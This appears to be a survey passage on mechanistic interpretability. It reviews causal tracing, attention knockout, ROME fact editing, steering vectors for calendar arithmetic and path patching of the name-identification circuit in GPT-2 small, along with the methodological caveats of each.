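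They also ran a version of path patching. They restored a clean state at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run, so the restored state could not change them. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Some of this difference is automatic, since a state near the top has few MLPs above it to freeze. The comparison with attention is more informative, because freezing the attention outputs at the same token produced no similar gap.

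From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP reads a representation of the subject and adds stored properties of that subject to the stream. In their account, the properties accumulate over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. They found the same two sites when they traced GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and two EleutherAI models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but the peaks were at different layers.

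### Noise or a different subject

Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject either with noise or by replacing it with a similar one of the same length, as in the Colosseum and Louvre example. They built 145 pairs of such prompts and restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak in the effects around layer 16, which was hardly visible when the subject was replaced. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers were restored at once, and the difference appeared in both probabilities and logit differences.

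Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, and they found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small. On the task of choosing between two names, certain attention heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. Under noise, they divided their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. When a different name replaced the original, the heads kept their usual pattern and attended to the other name. Restoring the components that control these heads fully recovered the correct answer after a replacement (a normalised logit difference of 1.04) but only half recovered it after noise (0.49).

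The gap may also arise because noise disrupts processing that the two landmarks share, so restoring that processing can add to the peak. Patching between the landmarks can't reveal this shared processing. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a more concentrated profile than noise did.

Meng and colleagues found that their results held under other kinds of noise, including noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings. But every variant still scrambled the subject, so these tests couldn't show the effect of replacing it with something meaningful.

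### Probability, logit difference and windows

The choice of measure affects which token seems most important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLPs across all layers, then divided the sum for the last subject token by the sum for the middle subject tokens.

| How the prompt was damaged | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
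| noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token of the name has by far the largest effect when measured in probability, as in the original study. Its lead is only slight in logit difference when the subject is replaced, and the middle tokens have a larger effect when noise is used instead. The apparent importance of the last subject token therefore depends partly on the use of probability, which magnifies some changes and compresses others.

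Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the name task, replacing a name left the right answer with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda's detection rule therefore missed one of two heads that other researchers had already identified as harmful. Both heads were detectable using the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

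The measured effect also depends on whether MLPs are restored together or one at a time. In Meng and colleagues' setting, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several MLPs together with the sum of the effects of restoring each alone. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the height of the sum. Restoring single layers gave a fairly weak peak, at layer 15.

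One explanation is that several layers do something together that none of them can do alone. Another is that restoring several layers together prevents damage that remains when only one is restored. If only layer 15's MLP output is clean, the MLP in layer 16 still receives a mostly damaged stream and adds a damaged output. Restoring both outputs removes that added damage. Zhang and Nanda advise researchers to try single layers first, and to attribute a windowed effect to the whole window. A peak "at layer 17" from a ten-layer window therefore refers to layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model.

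### Blocking the route to the last position

Causal tracing shows where a clean state can repair the answer, but it doesn't show when the last position reads the subject. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, measured this by cutting the connection. Their method, attention knockout, changes the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. If $s_{ij}$ is the score from comparing the query with the key, the weight is

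$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,s_{ij} + M_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\,s_{ik} + M_{ik}}}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is normally 0 for earlier positions. Setting $M_{ij} = -\infty$ makes the weight 0 in every head of a layer, so nothing can pass directly from $j$ to $i$ there. No state has to come from another prompt.

Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. They blocked attention across nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The last position thus seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject, and the order was the same when the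 prompt named the relation first.

They then used the logit lens to examine what the subject's last token contains by the time the last position reads it. They took the top 50 words and measured what share appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs at this token to zero reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. This agrees with Meng and colleagues about the importance of MLPs, but suggests that the lower layers contribute more than they found.

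The last step selects one of the many properties that this token represents. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one layer's attention output at the last position had the final answer as its top word when read through the logit lens, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In the attention cases, the answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000, so attention wasn't simply copying the most prominent word. For 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues used an approximation to find a head whose weights already link one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Some factual knowledge therefore seems to be in attention weights as well as in MLPs.

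Knockout also has sources of error. Information can bypass the block if other tokens picked it up from the subject in earlier layers, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked several layers together. The remaining attention weights also rise, because they must add up to 1, so each head takes in more than usual from the other positions. Some of the drop in probability may come from that change rather than from the missing subject information.

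### Finding a fact and overwriting it

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing the weights. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that returns a value vector when given a key vector. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they average the MLP's internal activations at the last subject token over several texts, which gives the key $k_*$. They then search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it is the MLP's output at that token. The edited matrix is

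$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text and keeps the disturbance to other memories small. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, as intended.

When ROME edited false facts into GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of rephrased ones. For 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, it still preferred the old, correct answer. Edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at layer 18, at the last subject token, close to where the MLP traces peak. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the MLPs there store the facts.

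That match compares averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing can show where to edit a particular fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that for many of them the tracing effect was largest at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers 4 to 9 that researchers usually edit. They then edited each fact at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise, and compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer.

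At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the fact's tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure needs some caution because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little difference among the other layers for tracing to predict. Most of the explained variance probably comes from separating the last layer from the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Although that left much of the variance unexplained, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit closely resembled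 it, with the model trained to give the right answer to a prompt with a noised subject. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Tracing locates states that contain information about the fact in a normal run, while editing needs a layer where a change can override that information. These can be different layers because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If the MLPs in layers 12 to 20 push the output toward "Seattle", a strong enough addition at layer 6 or layer 22 can still make the model predict "Paris". Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they present this idea as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

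ROME's procedure makes this likely, because it chooses $v_*$ by searching for an output that produces the new answer, and the search can succeed at a layer that had no part in producing the old one. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer, cites the mismatch as a reason for testing edits layer by layer.

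### Early attention in Qwen models

The models in these studies date from 2019 to 2022. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, including newer ones, using 100 correctly completed prompts for each. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B had the familiar peak in the early MLPs at the last subject token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring the early attention outputs had the larger effect, concentrated in the fourth layer. A DeepSeek model gave the same result, but DeepSeek built it by training a Qwen model further, so it isn't independent confirmation.

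The two kinds of test disagreed. When Choe and colleagues froze the early attention outputs at their corrupted values, as Meng and colleagues had done, the effect of restoring a state in the Qwen models hardly fell. They argue that freezing doesn't suppress attention enough. To check, they set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 words still related to the subject. By this measure, attention again mattered more than MLPs in the Qwen models.

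Early attention also carries information about the rest of the name to the last subject token, so removing it would damage recall even if the facts were stored elsewhere. Meng and colleagues had noticed stronger early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2, and suggested that a model with fewer layers has to process the name within a layer or two. The number of layers can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and doesn't show the pattern, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 28 and does. Choe and colleagues do show that the balance between attention and MLPs at the early site differs between model families.

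### Several routes to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (June 2026) asked which layers have to process a subject before the model can answer. They tested the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B and the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts it had answered correctly. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

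They first looked for the layer at which processing of the name can stop. They copied the states of the name's tokens after one layer into all later layers, so that these states stopped changing but other tokens could still attend to them. The earliest layer at which the states could be frozen with the model still answering correctly averaged 4.61 in Llama (relative depth 0.14) and 7.97 in Qwen (0.22), though for some facts it was 15 or even 20.

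In the Merkel example, processing can stop at layer 9. To test which earlier layers were necessary, they used a second prompt with a different name, "Bill Gates", for which the answer is "English". Feeding Merkel's embedding into layer 5, with Gates's states in the layers below, made the model answer "English", so that jump was too long. A jump to layer 4 preserved "German". From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that worked was to layer 8. The search continues until the name needs no more processing, and the layers used form a path.

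The average path had 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. Retrieval is distributed in the sense that no single layer was enough for most facts. The evidence that it is also non-contiguous is stronger in Qwen, where 78.6% of paths skipped at least one layer, than in Llama, where only 33.1% did. The averages imply that a Qwen path uses about 7 of the 9 layers up to its end and a Llama path about 4.9 of 5.6, so in Llama the name usually passes through almost every early layer.

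When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue past its usual stopping point, they found a different path to the same answer for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended much later, on average at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. For about a third of facts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also gave the right answer.

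Where the alternative paths end depends on which state the skipped layers receive. When those layers received Merkel's own earlier state instead of Gates's, the alternatives ended about four layers later in Llama and three in Qwen, while the usual paths hardly changed. The alternatives appear only when researchers interfere with the normal computation, and Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model ever uses them otherwise. These paths resemble self-repair, in which later components compensate for a damaged one.

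Hochman and colleagues describe the stopping point as the layer where the attribute becomes fully available. Their test supports only the weaker claim that the name's own tokens need no further processing. The state at layer 5 might contain "German", or it might only identify Angela Merkel well enough for attention heads in later layers to supply the language. Geva and colleagues found heads that encode links from subjects to answers in their weights, and these heads could do that.

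The final state on a path wasn't always enough, either. When the researchers kept it in the later layers but used Gates's states in all earlier layers, Llama failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.05%. For those facts, other tokens must also have received information from the name at earlier layers. About 15% of all paths needed the name's correct information to reach other tokens as early as layer 0, before the model could plausibly have recalled anything about the person.

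Hochman and colleagues suggest that their results explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. If recalling a fact depends on several steps, an edit can work by changing any necessary step, wherever the knowledge is. They didn't edit any weights to test this.

Much of the original account still holds. Replacing the name's states above the stopping point with another person's broke the answer for over 99% of facts on the usual path in both models, so these newer models also depend on a processed version of the subject. The new study doesn't test whether MLPs do that processing, because each step on a path is a whole layer, attention included. It also patches all the name's tokens together, so it can't confirm that the last one has a special role.

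Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP output did almost nothing, and they proposed that information accumulates over a range of layers. They did not claim that a fact is in one particular MLP layer, and the evidence is against that idea. Later work weakens the case for treating the peak at layer 15 or 17 as the place where the model recalls a fact. The height of that peak depends on the noise and the window, individual facts peak at other layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B the subject needs no more processing after about layer 5.

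## Steering the question and the answer in calendar arithmetic

In most of the recall prompts so far, changing the subject also changes the answer, so an experiment that transfers one usually transfers the other. Calendar questions make the two easier to separate. "Four months from January" and "Two months from March" both lead to May, so researchers can average over prompts that share an answer but differ in the month and the interval. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, used this to build one set of steering vectors for the question and another for the answer. Steering the question works mainly in the lower layers, and steering the answer mainly in the upper ones. Haim and McNamee conclude that the model switches from processing context to forming a prediction. Other researchers have inferred the same division from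 deleting layers.

### Building the vectors

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) introduced the prompts, which have the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Twelve intervals and twelve starting months give 144 prompts. Haim and McNamee look only at the logits of the twelve month names and take the month with the highest logit as the model's answer.

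To steer the question, they average the states at the month token over all prompts that contain a given month. This average is the month's centroid, written $c_L(\alpha)$ for month $\alpha$ at layer $L$. The steering vector from month $\alpha$ to month $\alpha'$ at layer $L$ is the difference between their centroids:

$$v_L = c_L(\alpha') - c_L(\alpha)$$

Adding the January-to-April vector at "January" should change the answer to the example from "May" to "August". Haim and McNamee build vectors for the interval token the same way, and call both kinds of steering input-centric.

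To steer the answer, they group the prompts by the month the model predicts and average the last-position states in each group. The output-centric vector is the difference between two of these averages, and they add it at the last position. Each layer has its own vectors of both kinds.

If $\gamma$ is the old answer, $\gamma'$ is the new one and $z$ is a logit, the change in preference is

$$\Delta = \big[z_{after}(\gamma') - z_{after}(\gamma)\big] - \big[z_{before}(\gamma') - z_{before}(\gamma)\big]$$

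(At least one version of the paper has "before" in the second term too, but then the old answer's logit cancels out, so the measure no longer compares the two answers.) For example, if "August" starts 6 logits below "May" and ends 2 above it, the change is 8. Unlike the normalised effect, this measure has no fixed value for complete success.

### Two curves that cross

In all three models, input-centric steering has a larger effect than output-centric steering in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and a smaller effect in roughly the last third. The switch would be near layer 21 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and near layer 19 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering the interval also works in the early layers, so the early effect doesn't depend on the steered word and the answer both being months.

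Haim and McNamee found the same pattern with days of the week and hours on a clock, although the models were less accurate on some of these questions:

| Task | Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 144 | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Days | 49 | 86% | 59% | 77% |
| Hours | 144 | 95% | 80% | 76% |

They define the change point as the intermediate layer where the output-centric curve is closest to the curve for steering the interval. A second method, which smooths the curves slightly and finds where they cross, gave change points that agreed across the three tasks to within 2.5% of the model's depth, or less than one layer in a 32-layer model. But the three tasks use the same kind of sum in nearly the same sentence, so their close agreement is weak evidence about other tasks.

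The architecture fixes both ends of the curves, as it does for whole-state swaps, so the curves had to cross somewhere. At the embedding, the January-to-April vector turns the embedding of "January" exactly into that of "April". The output-centric vector is zero there because "is" has the same embedding in every prompt.

The layer where the curves cross also depends on their heights. Doubling the length of every output-centric vector would probably raise the curve for those vectors and move the crossing to an earlier layer, even though the model would be unchanged.

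### Why the answer vector appears late

The output-centric vector benefits from the design of the prompts. If a model answers them all correctly, the group for each answer, such as "May", contains twelve prompts, in which each starting month and each interval appears once.

If the last position has received the month and the interval but hasn't yet combined them, its state is the sum of one part for each. Every answer's group then has the same average, so the steering vector is zero. Output-centric steering can therefore work only once the state contains something that depends on the month and the interval together.

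Swapping the whole last-position state can work at earlier layers, before the model has done the sum, so output-centric steering is better suited to finding when the model has computed the answer. Steering separates the question from the answer less cleanly when the model makes mistakes, because examples are grouped by the model's predictions and some months or intervals may then appear more often than others in a group. In Qwen, which gets 30% of the month questions wrong, the answer vectors may contain a good deal of information about the question.

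### When attention moves the month

The input-centric and output-centric vectors represent different things, but they also act at different positions, so the crossing could reflect attention moving information to the last position, without any general change in what the layers do.

Engels and colleagues had already found such a transfer in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Interventions on the month token lose their effect around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the month to the last position. The model computes the answer at that position around layers 20 to 25. To test whether attention helps compute the sum, they examined the ten most influential attention heads at the last position. Below layer 25, the month and the interval explained these heads' outputs almost as well without the answer as with it. They concluded that the MLPs compute the sum and attention only supplies the inputs.

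*Arithmetic in the Wild* found a similar order for weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, one of Haim and McNamee's models. The handoff in its experiments happens around half depth, before the crossing at two-thirds. If the month prompts in Llama 3.1 behave similarly, there is a range of layers in which steering the month token has lost most of its effect but the answer vector is still weak. In those layers, the model still has to combine the month with the interval, which it does at the last position, where Haim and McNamee's input-centric vectors don't act.

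In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much communication between tokens arithmetic requires. They gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers and restricted the model in three stages. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over prompts that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere. This kept the form of the task but removed information about the other numbers. In the next two layers, 15 and 16, only the last position could attend to the other tokens. In the remaining layers, it could attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker.

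The restricted model still gave the right answer on 99.5% of the sums that the full model solves, but its accuracy collapsed when the first stage lasted one layer longer. Two layers of transfer are therefore enough for this task, and they match the layers where Engels and colleagues saw information about the month move. When multiplying two numbers under the same restrictions, Llama-3-8B kept only 71.0% of the full model's correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B kept 50.3%, so the full model probably uses other routes as well.

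In other arithmetic experiments, the transfer looks less concentrated. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reads provisional predictions at the last position after each attention step and finds that numbers dominate after those in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21. The first number in the sum is the top prediction after at least one attention step in 49% of cases, but neither number is ever the top prediction after an MLP. The paper conjectures that these predictions are linked to transferred numbers. Patching gives firmer evidence in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), where replacing the outputs of particular attention modules strongly changes the result in every model tested.

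The calendar results support the view that the question's parts first reach the last position and the model then combines them. They give less support to the idea that the whole model switches from one kind of processing to another at a particular depth. A more direct test would steer the month at the last position, using vectors built from the states there. If steering worked in the layers between the handoff and the appearance of the answer, those layers would still be processing the question. Variengien and Winsor found something similar using swaps on questions about stories.

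### Evidence from ordinary text

Haim and McNamee also compared states at one fixed position across different passages, using sets of 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. At each layer, they tested whether states that point in similar directions lead to similar predictions. They measured the difference between two predictions with a symmetric form of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

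For the fourth token from the end, which varies between passages, direction and prediction were unrelated in the early layers and became positively correlated after the change point. Distances that also reflect the lengths of the states were less consistently related to the predictions. When the researchers shuffled the words of the passages, they found no consistent link between direction and prediction.

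For the full stop at the end of every passage, the correlation instead rose gradually through the layers, which doesn't suggest a sharp switch. This is the closer comparison with the calendar prompts, because they also always end in the same token, "is". Some correlation near the final layer is also unavoidable, because the direction of the final state determines the prediction.

### Direction and length

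The calendar vectors change both the direction of a state and its length, or norm. To separate the two, Haim and McNamee first changed only the direction. They scaled all states to length 1 before averaging them, gave the steered state the target group's average direction, and then restored its original length. In another experiment, they kept the direction and set the length to the target group's average.

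Changing the direction at the last position worked well in the late layers. Changing it at the month or interval token did little at any depth, apart from small early effects in one model on the days and hours tasks. Changing only the length had almost no effect anywhere.

Haim and McNamee suggest that the final step of the model explains why direction matters more. Leaving out bias terms, they write the final state as its length times a vector of length 1:

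$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{out}\,\lVert h_L\rVert\,\hat{h}_L\big)$$

The direction $\hat{h}_L$ determines the relative sizes of the logits. The length $\lVert h_L\rVert$ multiplies all of them by the same number, which makes the distribution sharper or flatter but can't change which token is most likely.

This formula leaves out the normalisation before the output matrix. In these models, that step rescales the final state to a standard size, so the state's original length has practically no effect, even on the sharpness. At lower layers, changing a state's length changes how much it counts relative to what later layers add. But the average lengths for two months or two answers are probably similar. If so, the length-only experiment made only small changes, and its null result was likely whether or not length matters in general.

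The failure of direction-only steering at the month token is harder to explain. Giving the embedding of "January" the direction of the embedding of "April" produces April's embedding at a slightly different length. Each layer normalises its input, so the first layer should process this state almost exactly as it would "April", and the answer should change.

The method also discards everything else in the state, but that probably isn't why it fails. Engels and colleagues replaced the month token's state with an average over all prompts, plus a two-dimensional component that represents the target month as a point on a circle. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost the same effect as copying the whole state from another prompt. Because the difference between the two results is unexplained, Haim and McNamee's result is weak evidence that direction controls the prediction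 only in late layers.

### The size of a steering vector

A vector's effect also depends on its length relative to that of the state it is added to. The residual stream grows with depth, according to earlier work cited in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026). For example, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10 turns the state by about 27 degrees. If the state's length is 100, the same vector turns it by only about 3 degrees, and after normalisation the next layer receives a much smaller change.

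Haim and McNamee's vectors are differences between real states, so they can grow with the stream, but their length relative to the state can still vary between layers and positions. A weak effect might mean that the groups' states hardly differ at that layer, or that they differ in a way that later layers don't use. Scaling every vector to the same fraction of the state's length would help distinguish these two explanations.

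Nettasinghe and Joseph instead used a fixed length at every layer of GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. They chose ten tasks with two classes each, such as positive and negative reviews. At each layer, they found the direction between the two classes' average last-position states and scaled it to length 1. They then added and subtracted a small multiple $\epsilon = 0.1$ of this vector before layer $k$ and calculated the gain:

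$$g_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[y^{(+\epsilon,k)}] - \mathbb{E}[y^{(-\epsilon,k)}]}{2\epsilon}$$

The score $y$ measures how far the final state lies along the last layer's class direction. The gain rose almost steadily towards the end of the model in some tasks, while in others it stayed high through the middle and late layers, or rose and then fell. Steering at the last position can therefore have an effect before the last third of the model, even when the added vector has the same length at every layer.

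Nettasinghe and Joseph compared steering schedules by their energy, the sum of the squared amounts added at each layer. Steering only at the last layer often took about ten times as much energy as their best schedule, which spread the additions over several layers.

They designed that schedule with a 32-dimensional linear approximation of the model. The approximation predicted the order of the layers' gains almost perfectly in GPT-2 Large, with rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 on the tasks shown, but the average correlation was only about 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2. Nettasinghe and Joseph present the approximation as valid only near the model's normal states. Haim and McNamee make a much larger change, moving a state from one group's average to another's, so the gain curves may not carry over to their experiments. The gain also measures a change in an internal score, and that score can change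 without changing the predicted token.

### How much the profiles vary between models

Haim and McNamee say it is unclear how far their findings generalise beyond one class of modular task, one text dataset and three model families. They also don't know how the organisation of the early layers produces the directions that control the answer later, and their averages over many contexts don't show how states develop within a single passage. The calendar wording may matter too, because Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had only trivial accuracy when the same kind of sum was written as plain modular addition.

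Other steering experiments give more reason to expect differences between models. In the rhyme experiments, only one of three models showed a handoff. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Both methods take a vector from prompts that contain examples of a task and insert it into a model to try to make it do the task when its prompt has no examples. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words.

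One method adds a function vector, which combines the average outputs of selected attention heads, to the model's hidden state. Da Silva and colleagues tried this at every layer and compared the resulting accuracy with each model's accuracy when given five examples in the prompt. With the usual strength and few heads, function vectors reached at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task pairs. Because the vector can be short compared with the hidden state, the researchers also tried larger numbers of heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64, which raised the share to 52%.

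The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Differences in vector length can't fully explain this variation, because the other method, the task vector, replaces the state instead of adding to it. Task vectors reached the 90% mark in 35% of pairs, and they often performed far worse on average across layers than at the best layer.

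## Path patching the circuit for names in GPT-2 small

In the calendar experiments, attention brings the parts of the question to the last position, and later layers combine them there. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a comparable sequence in GPT-2 small, one attention head at a time. Their prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification and generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was higher than the other name's by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

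Their explanation is a circuit, a subset of a model's components that together produce one behaviour. This circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. According to Wang and colleagues, these heads together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

### From the repeated name to the answer

GPT-2 small's layers are numbered 0 to 11. The process starts at the second "John", the first position where the model can detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads in layers 0 and 3 attend from there to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred.

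A second route to the same information takes two steps. Previous token heads in layers 2 and 4 record at "went", the token after the first "John", that the preceding token was "John". Induction heads in layers 5 and 6 then attend from the second "John" to this record. In other texts, induction heads help the model continue a repeated sequence by promoting B after "A B … A", but here their output signals that the name is a repeat.

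The next heads work at the last position, "to". S-inhibition heads (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and move the information that the name is repeated to the last position. This information changes the queries of the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10, which would otherwise attend to "John" as well. The name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name into the last position's stream, which raises the score for "Mary".

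| Group | Heads | Layers | Writes at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| duplicate token | 3 | 0, 3 | second "John" | first "John" |
| previous token | 2 | 2, 4 | "went" | first "John" |
| induction | 4 | 5, 6 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | "to" | second "John" |
| name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | "to" | "Mary" |
| backup name mover | 8 | 9, 10, 11 | "to" | varies |

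The negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The backup heads matter mostly when a researcher has removed the regular name movers.

### The path patching procedure

Patching a head's output in the ordinary way changes the input of every later component that reads it, so the result doesn't show which of them passed the effect on. Path patching changes only what one head, the sender, contributes to one target. The target can be the query, key or value input of another head, or the final residual stream.

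For each prompt, the donor is a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the donor's activations contain no information about which name to discard. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the donor prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and store every head's output.
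3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from run 1 and all other heads held at their outputs from run 2. Recompute the MLPs and normalisation steps, and record the input that now reaches the target.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the target's input with the value recorded in run 3. Recompute everything after the target, and compare the logit difference with that of run 2.

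Holding the other heads fixed in run 3 blocks every route from sender to target that passes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so Wang and colleagues count them as part of the direct route. If the target is the final residual stream, run 4 only applies the output step, and the result is the sender's direct effect on the prediction.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, averaging each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first) to the final residual stream caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching those from 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They next targeted the queries of the three helpful heads and found the S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They then found the duplicate token and induction heads by targeting the S-inhibition heads' values, and the previous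 token heads by targeting the induction heads' keys at "went".

*The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, points out that path patching on its own only identifies important heads. Working out what a head does takes other evidence, such as where it attends. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each of the three name movers would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For each of them, that name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

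### A pointer to the repeated name

The S-inhibition heads could direct attention away from "John" by passing on either the name itself, so that the name movers attend less to it wherever it occurs, or the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. The table gives the resulting logit differences, where a negative number means the model gives "John" a higher logit than the other name.

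| Information about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| from unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two kinds of information have roughly additive effects. In a simple fit to these numbers, position raises or lowers the logit difference by 2.31, and the name by 0.99. The heads therefore send mostly information about position. This seems to be the distance between the two mentions of the subject, since donor sentences with longer openings but the same distance left the logit difference practically unchanged.

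The pointer comes from the earlier duplicate token and induction heads. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences, and compared the drop in logit difference with the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. The drop was at least 88% as large when the other sentences had altered positions, but less than 8% as large when they repeated a different name in the same positions.

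### Direct and total effects

An S-inhibition head can be essential to the answer without raising the score of "Mary" itself. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give a general way to separate such effects. In a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that both add to the stream, the output is

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

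The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route through the network. Treating each appearance as a separate input gives

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

Setting only $x_1$ to the donor's value measures the direct effect of $f_0$. Setting only $x_3$ measures its effect through $f_1$, and setting both measures its total effect. The number of routes doubles with every added layer, so testing all of them in a large model is rarely practical.

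An example with invented numbers shows how far the two effects can differ. Suppose the logit difference is 3.6, of which one name mover in layer 9 contributes 3.0, one S-inhibition head in layer 8 contributes 0.1, and everything else contributes 0.5. The name mover's contribution is six times the gap between its attention to "Mary" (0.6) and to "John" (0.1). Without the S-inhibition head's information, the name mover would attend to both names equally and contribute nothing.

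- Replacing the S-inhibition head's output while holding the name mover fixed lowers the logit difference to 3.5, a direct effect of 0.1.
- Replacing it and letting the name mover respond lowers the logit difference to 0.5, a total effect of 3.1.
- Replacing the name mover's output with one that favours neither name lowers the logit difference to 0.6. This effect of 3.0 is entirely direct, because no later head in the example responds.

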